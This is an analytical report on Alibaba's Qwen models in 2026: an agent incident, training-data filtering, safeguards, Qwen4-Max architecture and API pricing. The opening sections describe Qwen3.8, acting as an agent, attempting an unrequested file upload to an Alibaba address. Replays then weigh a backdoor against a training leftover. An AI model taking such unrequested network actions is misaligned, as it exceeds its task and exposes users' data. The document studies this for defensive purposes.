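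The security company Check Point did its own replays three days later. Its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) examined whether the upload could have come from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model. Check Point cut off the recorded upload command just before the destination and let the model complete it 64 times. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. Since each appeared at least once, none can have appeared more than 13 times.

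A simple backdoor would presumably send data to the same place each time, so this result is evidence against one. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that needs a different trigger or uses many addresses. Check Point also found that the model was sensitive to trivial details. For example, swapping the order of two tool names in an earlier command changed how often a network command followed.

Wes points out that these replays start after the model has already begun to use a tool, so they leave out the decision that matters most. The chance of an unrequested upload to Alibaba is the product of two probabilities:

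chance of starting an unrequested upload × chance of then choosing an Alibaba address.

Replaying an unfinished upload command can only help to estimate how often the model sends an upload to Alibaba once it has started one. That rate could be high even if unrequested uploads to Alibaba were very rare. If the model started an unrequested upload once in 100,000 calls and sent one in four of those to Alibaba, an unrequested upload to Alibaba would happen once in 400,000 calls.

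### Backdoor or leftover from training?

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), researchers cited by TechCrunch thought it was more likely a leftover from training. Сизов (2026) explains how this could happen in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward them for completing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's own models had also picked up strange habits in such simulators.

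This explanation fits the details better than espionage does. The model sent a test string, whereas a spy would want real data, and it generated many different addresses when Check Point repeated the last step. VentureBeat found no storage area at the Beijing address, although one may have existed on the day of the test. An invented address can still be dangerous, because someone might later register it and receive whatever a model sends there.

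After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published its traces and a script for reproducing the completions. One initially sceptical researcher found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was hiding its intentions. Qwen was also not compared with other models, such as Llama or DeepSeek, in the same environment, so the behaviour might be peculiar to Qwen or common among agents. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has reported that agents from several providers reached live systems and read personal data during tests.

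Alibaba was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment outside business hours. By 27 October it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register.

Cohere stands to gain if governments become more wary of Chinese models. In the same post, it promoted its own models and called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also cover models running on government computers. A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Cohere's commercial interest is a good reason to check its interpretation, but the published trace still shows an unsafe action that nobody had requested.

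The incident also qualifies one advantage of open weights. Many organisations choose open-weight models to keep their data in-house, and developers had downloaded Flash-Next more than three million times. But an agent with a command line and an internet connection can upload data, unlike a model that only answers questions. KIberblick therefore recommends blocking an agent's outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the destinations that a task requires.

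Closed weights would not remove this risk. When a programmer uses Qwen4-Max as a coding agent, the model runs on Alibaba's servers, but the commands it writes may run on the programmer's own computer.

### What Alibaba changed for Qwen4-Max

At the model's November launch, Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's cyberattack skills. It kept data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Stan, these changes followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models.

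They can hardly have been a response to Cohere alone. Only 16 days passed between Cohere's post and the preview of Qwen4-Max. Pretraining such a large model usually takes weeks or months, so if Alibaba filtered the pretraining data, it must have decided to do so before Cohere's post. Removing attack material also would not directly address Cohere's finding, because uploading a test string takes no special attack skill. The more obvious remedies are cleaner practice environments and training that penalises actions nobody asked for.

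Stan's account is based on Alibaba's own statement. It does not describe the filter, give the share of data removed, or specify whether Alibaba filtered the pretraining text, the later practice tasks or both. It also includes no scores from before and after the change. A government institute or security company could test the finished model through the API, but only Alibaba could compare it with a version trained on the unfiltered data.

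Moonshot did publish such a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

| | Score | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% | |
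| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 57.5 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 48 points |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The rest probably came largely from better programming, planning and use of tools, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The same may be true of Qwen4-Max, since Alibaba designed it for programming and long tasks.

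### Where can a developer draw the line?

Attackers and defenders both need to find the flaws in a program. For example, a program might read a number from a file and set aside that much memory without checking whether the rest of the file is longer. Both the programmer repairing it and the attacker exploiting it have to understand that an oversized file could overwrite other data. The repair can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong and then look for machines that still run the old one.

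The two kinds of work differ at later stages. A defender has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a fix. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a reliable way of controlling someone else's machine, avoid detection and keep access. Alibaba's distinction makes most sense at these stages, because it could keep practice tasks that reward a correct repair and remove those that reward taking over a system.

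Even so, defenders need some knowledge of attacks. They often show that a flaw is exploitable to persuade the software maker to fix it quickly, and companies hire testers to break into their systems with permission. The task in Cohere's test, writing a good rule for detecting malicious downloads, also requires knowing what they look like, so a filter that removed every description of them would make the model worse at defence too.

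This overlap makes filtering costly even with a fairly accurate classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Take an invented collection of a million programming documents, of which 10,000 are mainly useful for attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have the following results:

- attack documents removed: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- useful documents removed: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500
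- attack documents left: 1,000

About 85% of the removed documents would be useful, and the model could still learn from 1,000 attack documents. A stricter filter would catch more of those attack documents but also remove more useful ones. The share of data removed is therefore not enough to judge a filter. The model's scores on both attack and defence would be more informative.

### What research on filtering has found

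The best-known evidence for filtering comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, which a classifier then examined more closely.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject and did not get worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biological-threat text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods that add safeguards after pretraining. Models can apparently relearn knowledge they were trained to suppress much faster than they can learn it for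 the first time.

Other results vary with the method and the subject. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that removing individual tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, and in the largest models tested it set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have.

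These findings are encouraging for Alibaba's approach to weapons of mass destruction, although Alibaba described additional safety training for that risk and did not mention removing data. They apply less well to cyberattacks, for several reasons.

Dangerous biological knowledge includes many specialised facts that a model can't easily work out for itself. Skill at cyberattacks depends more on programming and persistence, which a model also learns from harmless work. The scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with this, since it was still good at hacking without the removed material.

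*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This limitation matters more in cybersecurity, where an agent usually has access to the program and may be able to look up similar flaws online. A million-token context window can hold a lot of such material.

An agent can also learn from trial and error. It can usually see within seconds whether a command has worked, so it can try many approaches and keep the best. Biological experiments are slower and require a laboratory. Filtering may still remove knowledge of unusual techniques or make attacks less reliable, but measuring that would require an experiment like *Deep Ignorance* with cyber data and a much larger model. Qwen4-Max has about 350 times as many parameters as the models in that study.

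### Safeguards in closed and downloadable models

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from developing a skill, while safety training mostly teaches it to refuse certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests usually remains in the weights, where fine-tuning can make it accessible again.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Applies to every user | Lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material |
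| Training the model to refuse | Users may find wording that gets around it | Users can also remove it by fine-tuning |
| Screening requests and answers | The provider can do this on its servers | Users can leave it out |
| Suspending accounts | The provider can cut off an abuser | The maker has no control over access |

Filtering training data is thus especially valuable for open models, because it is one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone with enough hardware and suitable data can try to restore the skills that the company left out. Restoring them takes more effort than removing refusals, but the model still scores 81%, so many attackers would have little need to try.

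With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba can combine filtering with controls on its own servers. These controls can use information that isn't available when training data is filtered, such as who is making a request. A program's owner and a criminal may use identical words to ask the model to examine the program for flaws. Alibaba can check customers' identities and give verified security companies more freedom than anonymous users, although these checks are sometimes wrong.

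This extra control is a possible safety argument for keeping the weights closed, but it does not extend to the smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba releases openly. Alibaba's safeguards for Qwen4-35B-A3B have to come mainly from what the model learned in training, and the company's statement about removing attack data, as Stan reports it, concerns only Qwen4-Max.

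## November 2026: the size and pretraining of Qwen4-Max

Alibaba described the design of Qwen4-Max in a blog post on launch day, 16 November 2026. According to Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, the main network, or backbone, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for each token. An n-gram table, which stores learned vectors for short phrases, has another 328 billion. The total is about 2.73 trillion, so the usual figure of 2.4 trillion leaves out 12% of the parameters.

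The layers come in groups of four, three with GDN followed by one with QSA. Four parallel residual branches run through the whole stack, and every block reads from and writes to them through gates. The n-gram table feeds only into the second layer. At the output, an extra module predicts several tokens ahead, as in Flash-Next.

凤凰网 reports that the model also has "native" vision, a term developers generally use when they train a model on images and text together instead of adding image input to a finished language model. Qwen4-Max also accepts video, like the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max.

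### Compared with Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba built Qwen3.8-Max on the architecture of Qwen3.5, an earlier and smaller model. For Qwen4-Max, it kept the backbone the same size but changed much of its internal structure.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| N-gram parameters | None | 328 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 95 billion | 71 billion |
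| Active share of the backbone | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Operations per token (estimate) | 190 billion | 142 billion |
| Each group of four layers | 3 GDN, 1 ordinary attention | 3 GDN, 1 QSA |
| Residual connections | One stream | Four gated branches |
| Number of layers | 92 | Not disclosed |
| Experts per layer | 512, plus one shared | Not disclosed |
| Context window (hosted) | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

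The estimates in the fifth row assume two operations per active parameter:

Qwen3.8-Max: 2 × 95 billion = 190 billion operations

Qwen4-Max: 2 × 71 billion = 142 billion operations

The new model therefore needs about 25% less computation per token. It needs more memory, however, because the backbone is as large as before and the n-gram table is added to it. At one byte per parameter, the table would take up 328 gigabytes, although a server can keep it in ordinary memory.

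Alibaba has not explained how it cut 24 billion active parameters. It may have sent each token to fewer experts. Each expert in Qwen3.8-Max has about 50.3 million parameters, so using one fewer per token in each of the 92 layers would save about 4.6 billion. If nothing else changed, Alibaba would have had to cut the number of experts per token from eleven to about six. It could also have made the experts or attention layers smaller. The total cuts were probably larger than 24 billion, because the gates on the residual branches add active parameters.

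For long inputs, the saving is likely to be much more than a quarter, because QSA also replaces the full attention in every fourth layer of Qwen3.8-Max. In Flash-Next, for example, ordinary attention in the 12 attention layers would take about 148 billion multiplications per token at the end of a million-token input, compared with 6 billion for all the active parameters. QSA reduces the 148 billion to about 2 billion. The same calculation isn't possible for Qwen4-Max without its settings, but comparing tokens must also make up a large part of Qwen3.8-Max's computation at that length.

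### How bits per byte works

Alibaba tested the base model, Qwen4-Max-Base, by measuring how well it predicted text. It reported the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so lower scores are better. An English letter takes up one byte. A token in the text takes one bit to encode if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, two bits if the probability was 1/4, and three if it was 1/8. In general, a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it.

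Take the phrase "New York City", which is 13 bytes long including the spaces, and two invented models with different tokenizers:

- Model A splits the phrase into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/16, 1/2 and 1/4. The cost is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 bits.
- Model B treats "New York" as a single token and gives its two tokens probabilities of 1/32 and 1/4. The cost is 5 + 2 = 7 bits.

Both models score 7/13 ≈ 0.54 bits per byte, as they should, because both gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/128. An average per token would be misleading, since it is 2.3 bits for model A and 3.5 for model B. Bits per byte is therefore a better measure than loss per token for comparing models from different companies.

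### The base-model results

Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max-Base with Qwen3.8-Max-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro on four internal test sets covering knowledge, code, question answering and STEM. Park reports that the new model had the lowest score of the five in every area, about 5% to 13% lower than its predecessor's.

The largest improvement was in knowledge, where the score fell from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte. (Alibaba's chart multiplies the scores by ten.) If a token is four bytes long on average, the loss fell from 2.24 to 1.94 bits per token, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 21% to 26%. This is a considerable gain for a model that does a quarter less computation per token.

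The comparison with Qwen3.8-Max is the most informative part, because Alibaba knows both models thoroughly and ran them on the same texts. It is good evidence that Alibaba now gets better predictions from fewer active parameters, but it can't show why, since the models may differ in the amount and quality of their training text as well as in design. With the same training computation, Alibaba could have trained Qwen4-Max on about a third more text than Qwen3.8-Max (95/71 ≈ 1.34).

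In the August experiments on small models, adding the largest n-gram table lowered the loss by 3.7%, and replacing ordinary residual connections with GR lowered it by 1.7%. As a rough guess, these design changes together contributed a little over 5%, which is close to the smallest of the four improvements. A fall of 13% probably also required something else, such as better data or longer training, unless the design changes help more in a larger model or on texts full of facts.

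Bits per byte is another way of expressing loss. In the August tests, loss kept falling with larger n-gram tables after benchmark scores had levelled off, so bits per byte may overstate the improvement users would notice from the table.

The comparison with other companies' models is weaker evidence, because results depend heavily on the test text. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a startup that develops AI for programming, includes scores for several open base models on three private test sets:

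| Base model | Code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |

DeepSeek's score is more than three times as high on mathematics as on code, so a figure such as 0.486 means little unless the reader knows what text was used. The ranking also changes with the text. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are almost level on code and research papers, but Nemotron's score is 9% lower on mathematics. A company that chooses its own test texts could therefore produce a lead of that size without dishonesty, for example by testing on documents similar to those it collects for training.

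It is also unclear which versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro Alibaba tested, because its chart labels the DeepSeek model "Base" but not these two. If Alibaba used the finished versions, the comparison was unfair to them, because training a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary documents.

### A pretraining run without loss spikes

Alibaba said the loss never spiked during pretraining, and attributed this mostly to the new architecture and improvements in optimization. If so, the stability it had reported for Flash-Next carried over to the much larger model.

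However, the new architecture may not have been necessary for this. In 2025 Alibaba made the same claim for Qwen3-Max, which had an older design. The Decoder reported at the time that the model's loss curve was smooth and that the team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The stress tests in the August paper are better evidence for the new design because they compared it directly with the old one.

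Alibaba also published the loss curve of Qwen4-Max, which falls from around 1.8 to about 1.04. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model ended up giving the correct token a typical probability of about 35%. The curve seems to omit the beginning of training. An untrained model that spread its guesses evenly over Flash-Next's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens would have a loss of about 12.4, and Qwen4-Max presumably started near that. The graph is therefore little help in judging the first steps, when training can be particularly unstable.

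The horizontal axis gives the percentage of training completed, not the number of tokens, so a run on 20 trillion tokens would look just as long as one on 60 trillion. The difference matters because the number of tokens is what outsiders need to estimate the computation. By the common rule of six operations per active parameter and token, which Magic also uses, the two runs would take

6 × 71 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations

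6 × 71 billion × 60 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The first is just below the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the second is well above it. Alibaba used to be more open about this, and Alibaba Cloud reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Max. With the same number of tokens, Qwen4-Max would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Besides the number of training tokens, Alibaba has not disclosed the sources of the training text, the total computation, the type and number of chips, or how long training took. It has not published a technical report on the model. The launch post describes the architecture but leaves out most of the settings another laboratory would need to reproduce it.

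Readers can infer some of these missing details from the August paper. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Qwen's description of Flash-Next as "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4".

| | Stated for Qwen4-Max | Published for Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | Not disclosed | 48 |
| QSA | Selects small blocks, with no sizes given | Blocks of 4 tokens, up to 512 at a time |
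| Residual branches | Four, with read and write gates | Four, each with 2,560 entries |
| N-gram table | 328 billion parameters, in the second layer | 51 billion parameters, in the second layer |
| Predicting ahead | An extra module, with no results given | 4.07 tokens accepted per pass with QSA |
| Optimizer | Not named | Muon for most of the large weight grids |

Some of the missing values can be guessed. The number of layers is probably a multiple of four, since the layers come in groups of four. Four tokens is a reasonable guess for the block size, because blocks of that size did well in Alibaba's August tests. The number of blocks that QSA selects is harder to infer. Alibaba might have raised it to make its flagship model more reliable on long documents, or kept it low to save computation.

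The size of the n-gram table allows a more specific guess. In Flash-Next, each entry in the table has 2,560 numbers, as many as one residual branch. Qwen3.8-Max represents each token with 8,192 numbers. If Qwen4-Max has kept that width for its branches and its table entries, the table has

328 billion / 8,192 ≈ 40 million entries,

exactly twice as many as Flash-Next's, within rounding. Such a round result makes the guess plausible, but 20 million entries of twice the width would fit just as well.

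Researchers can check some of these ideas on the small open model Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as having the latest Qwen architecture, and the model's files contain its exact settings. Alibaba probably treats any setting it shares with Flash-Next as standard for the family. Settings that differ between the two small models are a poor guide to what Alibaba chose for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

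## November 2026: prices and the lower cost per task

Qwen4-Max is cheaper to use than Qwen3.8-Max, although its backbone is the same size. On Alibaba's international API, a million input tokens cost $1.50 and a million output tokens cost $4.50, according to Stan. Output tokens include the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Cached input, which is prompt text the service has already processed, costs $0.075 per million tokens, according to the price tracker *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

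The table compares these prices with those of Qwen3.8-Max. The older international prices come from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and the Chinese ones from Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*.

| Price per million tokens | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, input | $2.00 | $1.50 | 25% |
| International, output | $6.00 | $4.50 | 25% |
| International, cached input | $0.25 | $0.075 | 70% |
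| China, input | 12 yuan | 10 yuan | 17% |
| China, output | 36 yuan | 30 yuan | 17% |

In China, cached input starts at 0.5 yuan, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

Qwen4-Max's price per token stays the same up to the full million-token window, while Alibaba triples the price for Qwen3.7-Plus once a request exceeds 256K tokens. Sending Qwen4-Max a million-token archive costs $1.50 the first time and 7.5 cents for each later request that reuses the cached text, plus the charge for output.

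The 70% cut on cached input applies to customers who used implicit caching, in which the service detects repeated text automatically. The cut is 56% for those who already used explicit caching, in which the customer marks the text to keep and pays to store it, because their old price was lower. CometAPI, a company that sells access to models, lists the price of reading cached text with Qwen3.8-Max as $0.25 for implicit caching and $0.17 for explicit. According to TrustList's *Qwen4-Max launch*, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $1.875, which the customer recovers the first time they reuse them. Storing them for an hour costs $3, which takes two reuses to recover.

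### Subscriptions and the end of the preview

Developers can still use Qwen4-Max through the Token Plan subscription, which was the only way to use the model during the preview. Alibaba bills the plan in units called Credits. Kowalski (2026), in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing*, advises subscribers to compare how many Credits they used per task before and after the switch in late November.

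User comments collected in GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)* describe discounts of 80% during the day in Beijing and 92% at night, until 25 November. If those discounts applied to the preview, a task became five times as expensive for daytime users when the discounts ended, and more than twelve times as expensive for night users. User comments are weak evidence, but TrustList gives the same date for the closure of the preview.

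People who don't write software can use the model in Alibaba's office assistant. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans* (2026) reported a flagship plan at 128 yuan a month. At API prices, 128 yuan would pay for about eleven tasks like those in Alibaba's own test of office work.

### What Work360 measures

That test is Work360, Alibaba's main evidence that Qwen4-Max is cheaper to run. According to DoNews' *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (2026), the Qwen team developed it to simulate complex professional work, divided into 26 fields, 182 subfields and 721 specialities. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69 at an average cost of $1.67 per task, compared with 47.74 and $4.43 for Qwen3.8-Max.

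The new model also used fewer tokens. The savings depend on the reasoning effort:

| Test | Tokens saved at "high" effort | Tokens saved at "xhigh" effort |
|---|---|---|
| Work360 | 35% | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 49% | 48% |

Outsiders cannot run Work360 to check these figures. The launch reports describe its categories but do not give the number of tasks or the grading method, which could involve experts, a program or another language model. They also omit several details that affect cost: the effort setting used for the two averages, the share of input that came from the cache, and whether the token counts include input or only output.

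### Why reports give 58, 60, 62 and 67%

The cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, which matches the 62% drop that Park reports. TechNode gives the results of the same test in yuan, where the cost fell 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16. TMTPost rounds the saving to 60%, and DoNews says "over 60%" in its headline but 58% in the article.

Converting both amounts at one exchange rate would leave the percentage unchanged, so currency alone can't explain the gap between 58 and 62%. Dividing the yuan costs by the dollar costs gives the answer:

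Qwen3.8-Max: 26.58 / 4.43 = 6.00

Qwen4-Max: 11.16 / 1.67 = 6.68

These are almost exactly the ratios between Alibaba's Chinese and international price lists. Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan per million input tokens in China and $2.00 abroad, a ratio of 6.00. Qwen4-Max costs 10 yuan and $1.50, a ratio of 6.67. Alibaba evidently applied both price lists to the same token counts, and the saving is larger in dollars because it cut international prices more.

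The 67% comes from a different test, by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, in which the average cost per task fell from $10.02 to $3.27, as reported in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026).

### How much of the saving comes from cheaper tokens?

On Work360, the new cost is 0.377 times the old one. The number of tokens fell to between 0.65 and 0.76 of its old level, depending on the effort setting. The cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price per token, so

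0.377 = 0.65 × 0.58 at "high" effort

0.377 = 0.76 × 0.50 at "xhigh" effort.

The average price per token therefore fell by 42 to 50%, much more than the 25% cut in input and output prices. At the old prices, using fewer tokens would have lowered the cost from $4.43 to between $2.88 and $3.37. Cutting every price by 25% would have lowered it further, to between $2.16 and $2.53. Only the much larger cut in the price of cached input can account for the rest of the drop to $1.67.

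The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how much cached input mattered. If s is its share of the old bill, and the model saved the same proportion of every kind of token, then

0.30 s + 0.75 (1 − s) = 0.58 or 0.50.

This gives a share of about 38% at "high" effort and 56% at "xhigh". Both figures would change if Alibaba's token counts cover only output, or if the average costs come from mixed effort settings.

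### Why agents resend the same text

Cached input makes up so much of the bill because the model does not retain earlier requests. When an agent sends back the result of a command, the request must also contain the original instructions, the documents, and everything the model and its tools have produced so far. Without a cache, the service would process all of this text again at every step.

The cache lowers the price only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If an agent put the current time in the first line of every prompt, everything after the time would be billed at the full price.

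Take an invented job that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents and runs for 40 steps. In each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns another 1,000, so every request is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. The input over all 40 requests adds up to

40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 2,360,000 tokens.

Only 98,000 of these are new: the first 20,000 and the 2,000 added in each of the 39 later requests. The service has already processed the rest. Leaving out any fees for storing the text, the bill at each model's prices is:

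| | Tokens | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 98,000 | $0.196 | $0.147 |
| Cached input | 2,262,000 | $0.566 | $0.170 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.240 | $0.180 |
| Total | 2,400,000 | $1.002 | $0.497 |

Cached input was the largest item on the old bill, and its lower price accounts for almost four fifths of the saving. The total falls by half for the same number of tokens. Without a cache, the job would cost $4.96 with the old model and $3.72 with the new one.

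If Qwen4-Max finishes in 30 steps instead of 40, the total number of tokens drops to 1.5 million, a reduction of 37.5%, because the steps it avoids have the longest prompts. The bill falls to $0.36, 64% less than the old model's. A modest improvement in planning and a cheaper cache are enough to produce a saving like the one Alibaba reports.

### The independent measurement

Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on coding, knowledge work, science and general questions, each of which counts for a quarter of its Intelligence Index. The cost per task is a weighted average over the Index's tasks. This figure is better evidence than Work360 because Alibaba neither chose the tasks nor ran the test.

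It also supports the importance of input prices. Qwen4-Max wrote about 105,000 tokens per task and Qwen3.8-Max about 171,000. At list prices, this output cost

Qwen3.8-Max: 171,000 × $6.00 / 1,000,000 ≈ $1.03

Qwen4-Max: 105,000 × $4.50 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.47.

The remaining $8.99 and $2.80 must be mostly input costs. This part fell by 69%, close to the 70% price cut on cached tokens. If both models processed the same amount of text, nearly all the input spending was on cached tokens. If Qwen4-Max also processed 39% less text, in line with its shorter output, cached tokens made up a little over half of the input spending.

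Agents can read far more text than they write. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, on a model released in December by a Chinese competitor, reports 13.9 billion input tokens and 143 million output tokens for the whole test, or 97 tokens read for every one written. In the hypothetical job above, the ratio is 59 to one. The price of output, which buyers often look at first, is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of such work.

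### Prices and costs compared with rivals

Qwen4-Max has a low list price even among Chinese models, but its advantage is smaller in cost per task. The table's price limits for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are based on 一水's statements that Qwen4-Max's output costs less than half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro's and less than a tenth as much as GPT-6 Astra's. The price of Claude Opus 5.5 comes from *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026), and that of Gemini 4 Hydrogen comes from TrustList.

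| Model | Output price per million tokens | Artificial Analysis cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M4 | $3.10 | $1.74 |
| Qwen4-Max | $4.50 | $3.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $6.00 | $10.02 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $7.50 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Over $9 | $3.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20.00 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Over $45 | |

A model's list price can be a misleading guide to what a task costs. Qwen3.8-Max's output price was at least a third lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but its average task cost 2.7 times as much. Kimi may have needed fewer steps, produced less output or had cheaper cached input. Qwen4-Max's output price is less than half of Kimi's, but it is only 11% cheaper per task.

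Cost per task can also favour Alibaba. 一水 describes a user who had Qwen4-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild the same film scene as a 3D model. Qwen4-Max cost about an eleventh as much, although its list prices are only 63% lower than Opus's for input and 78% lower for output. The gap was wider than the list prices presumably because Opus processed considerably more text. This was one job, and the user reported the costs.

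Artificial Analysis counts the cost of every attempt, including those that fail. A business cares more about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how often the model succeeds and what it costs to check the result:

cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose one model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $4 and succeeds 90% of the time. A finished task then costs $5.00 with the first and $4.44 with the second. If an employee also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $21.67 and $15.56, so the model with the lower price per attempt costs much more per finished task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than Qwen4-Max on the Intelligence Index, so a few extra retries could easily erase Qwen4-Max's 11% cost advantage.

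### Cheaper computation or a smaller margin?

Using fewer tokens per task saves money for both the customer and Alibaba. It is harder to tell whether the lower price per token reflects lower costs or a smaller profit.

Cheaper computation could explain the 25% cut on input and output, because Qwen4-Max has 25% fewer active parameters. If computation is the main limit, each chip can process a third more tokens, and at three quarters of the price it earns as much as before:

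1.33 × 0.75 ≈ 1.

Alibaba also left the price of Qwen3.8-Max unchanged after the launch. This is consistent with the new model being cheaper to run, although the company may just want customers to switch.

The Chinese prices point to another cause. Computation per token fell equally for customers everywhere, but Alibaba cut prices by 17% in China and 25% abroad. Its price list, which gives both in yuan, shows how much more it charges in Singapore than in Beijing for a million input tokens:

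| Model | Beijing | Singapore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 12 yuan | 18.736 yuan | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 yuan | 14.988 yuan | 25% |
| Qwen4-Max | 10 yuan | 10.938 yuan | 9% |

The list converts dollars at about 7.3 to 7.5 yuan. 一水 uses a rate of about 6.7, at which the difference shrinks from 40% to 12% and then to almost nothing. At either rate, part of the international price cut came from removing a surcharge on foreign customers, which is unrelated to the new architecture.

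The 70% cut on cached input is even harder to attribute to cheaper computation. Deutscher credits QSA with lowering infrastructure costs, but QSA does not shrink the cache, and in Alibaba's August tests it did not increase speed below about 64,000 tokens. Competition may have been a bigger reason for the cut. Qwen4-Max's discount for cached input is now 95%, up from 87.5%, and MiniMax offers 94%. Alibaba Cloud's general documentation still lists 90% as the usual discount.

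There was probably room to cut prices even without a new design. In the vLLM test of Qwen3.8-Max described earlier, a fully loaded server with eight chips processed about 62 million tokens an hour. If each chip costs $5 an hour, an assumed figure, that comes to

(8 × $5) / 62 million ≈ $0.65 per million tokens,

compared with list prices of $2 for input and $6 for output. The estimate leaves out staff, idle time and the cost of developing the model, and Alibaba may use different chips. Outsiders can make it at all only because they can run Qwen3.8-Max themselves.

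They can't do the same for Qwen4-Max, but the small open model offers an indirect test. Qwen4-35B-A3B and its predecessor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have similar numbers of total and active parameters. Running both on the same machine, with prompts of different lengths, would give a fair estimate of how much computation the new architecture saves. If the saving at typical prompt lengths were far smaller than Alibaba's price cuts, a lower profit margin would be the likelier explanation for the difference.

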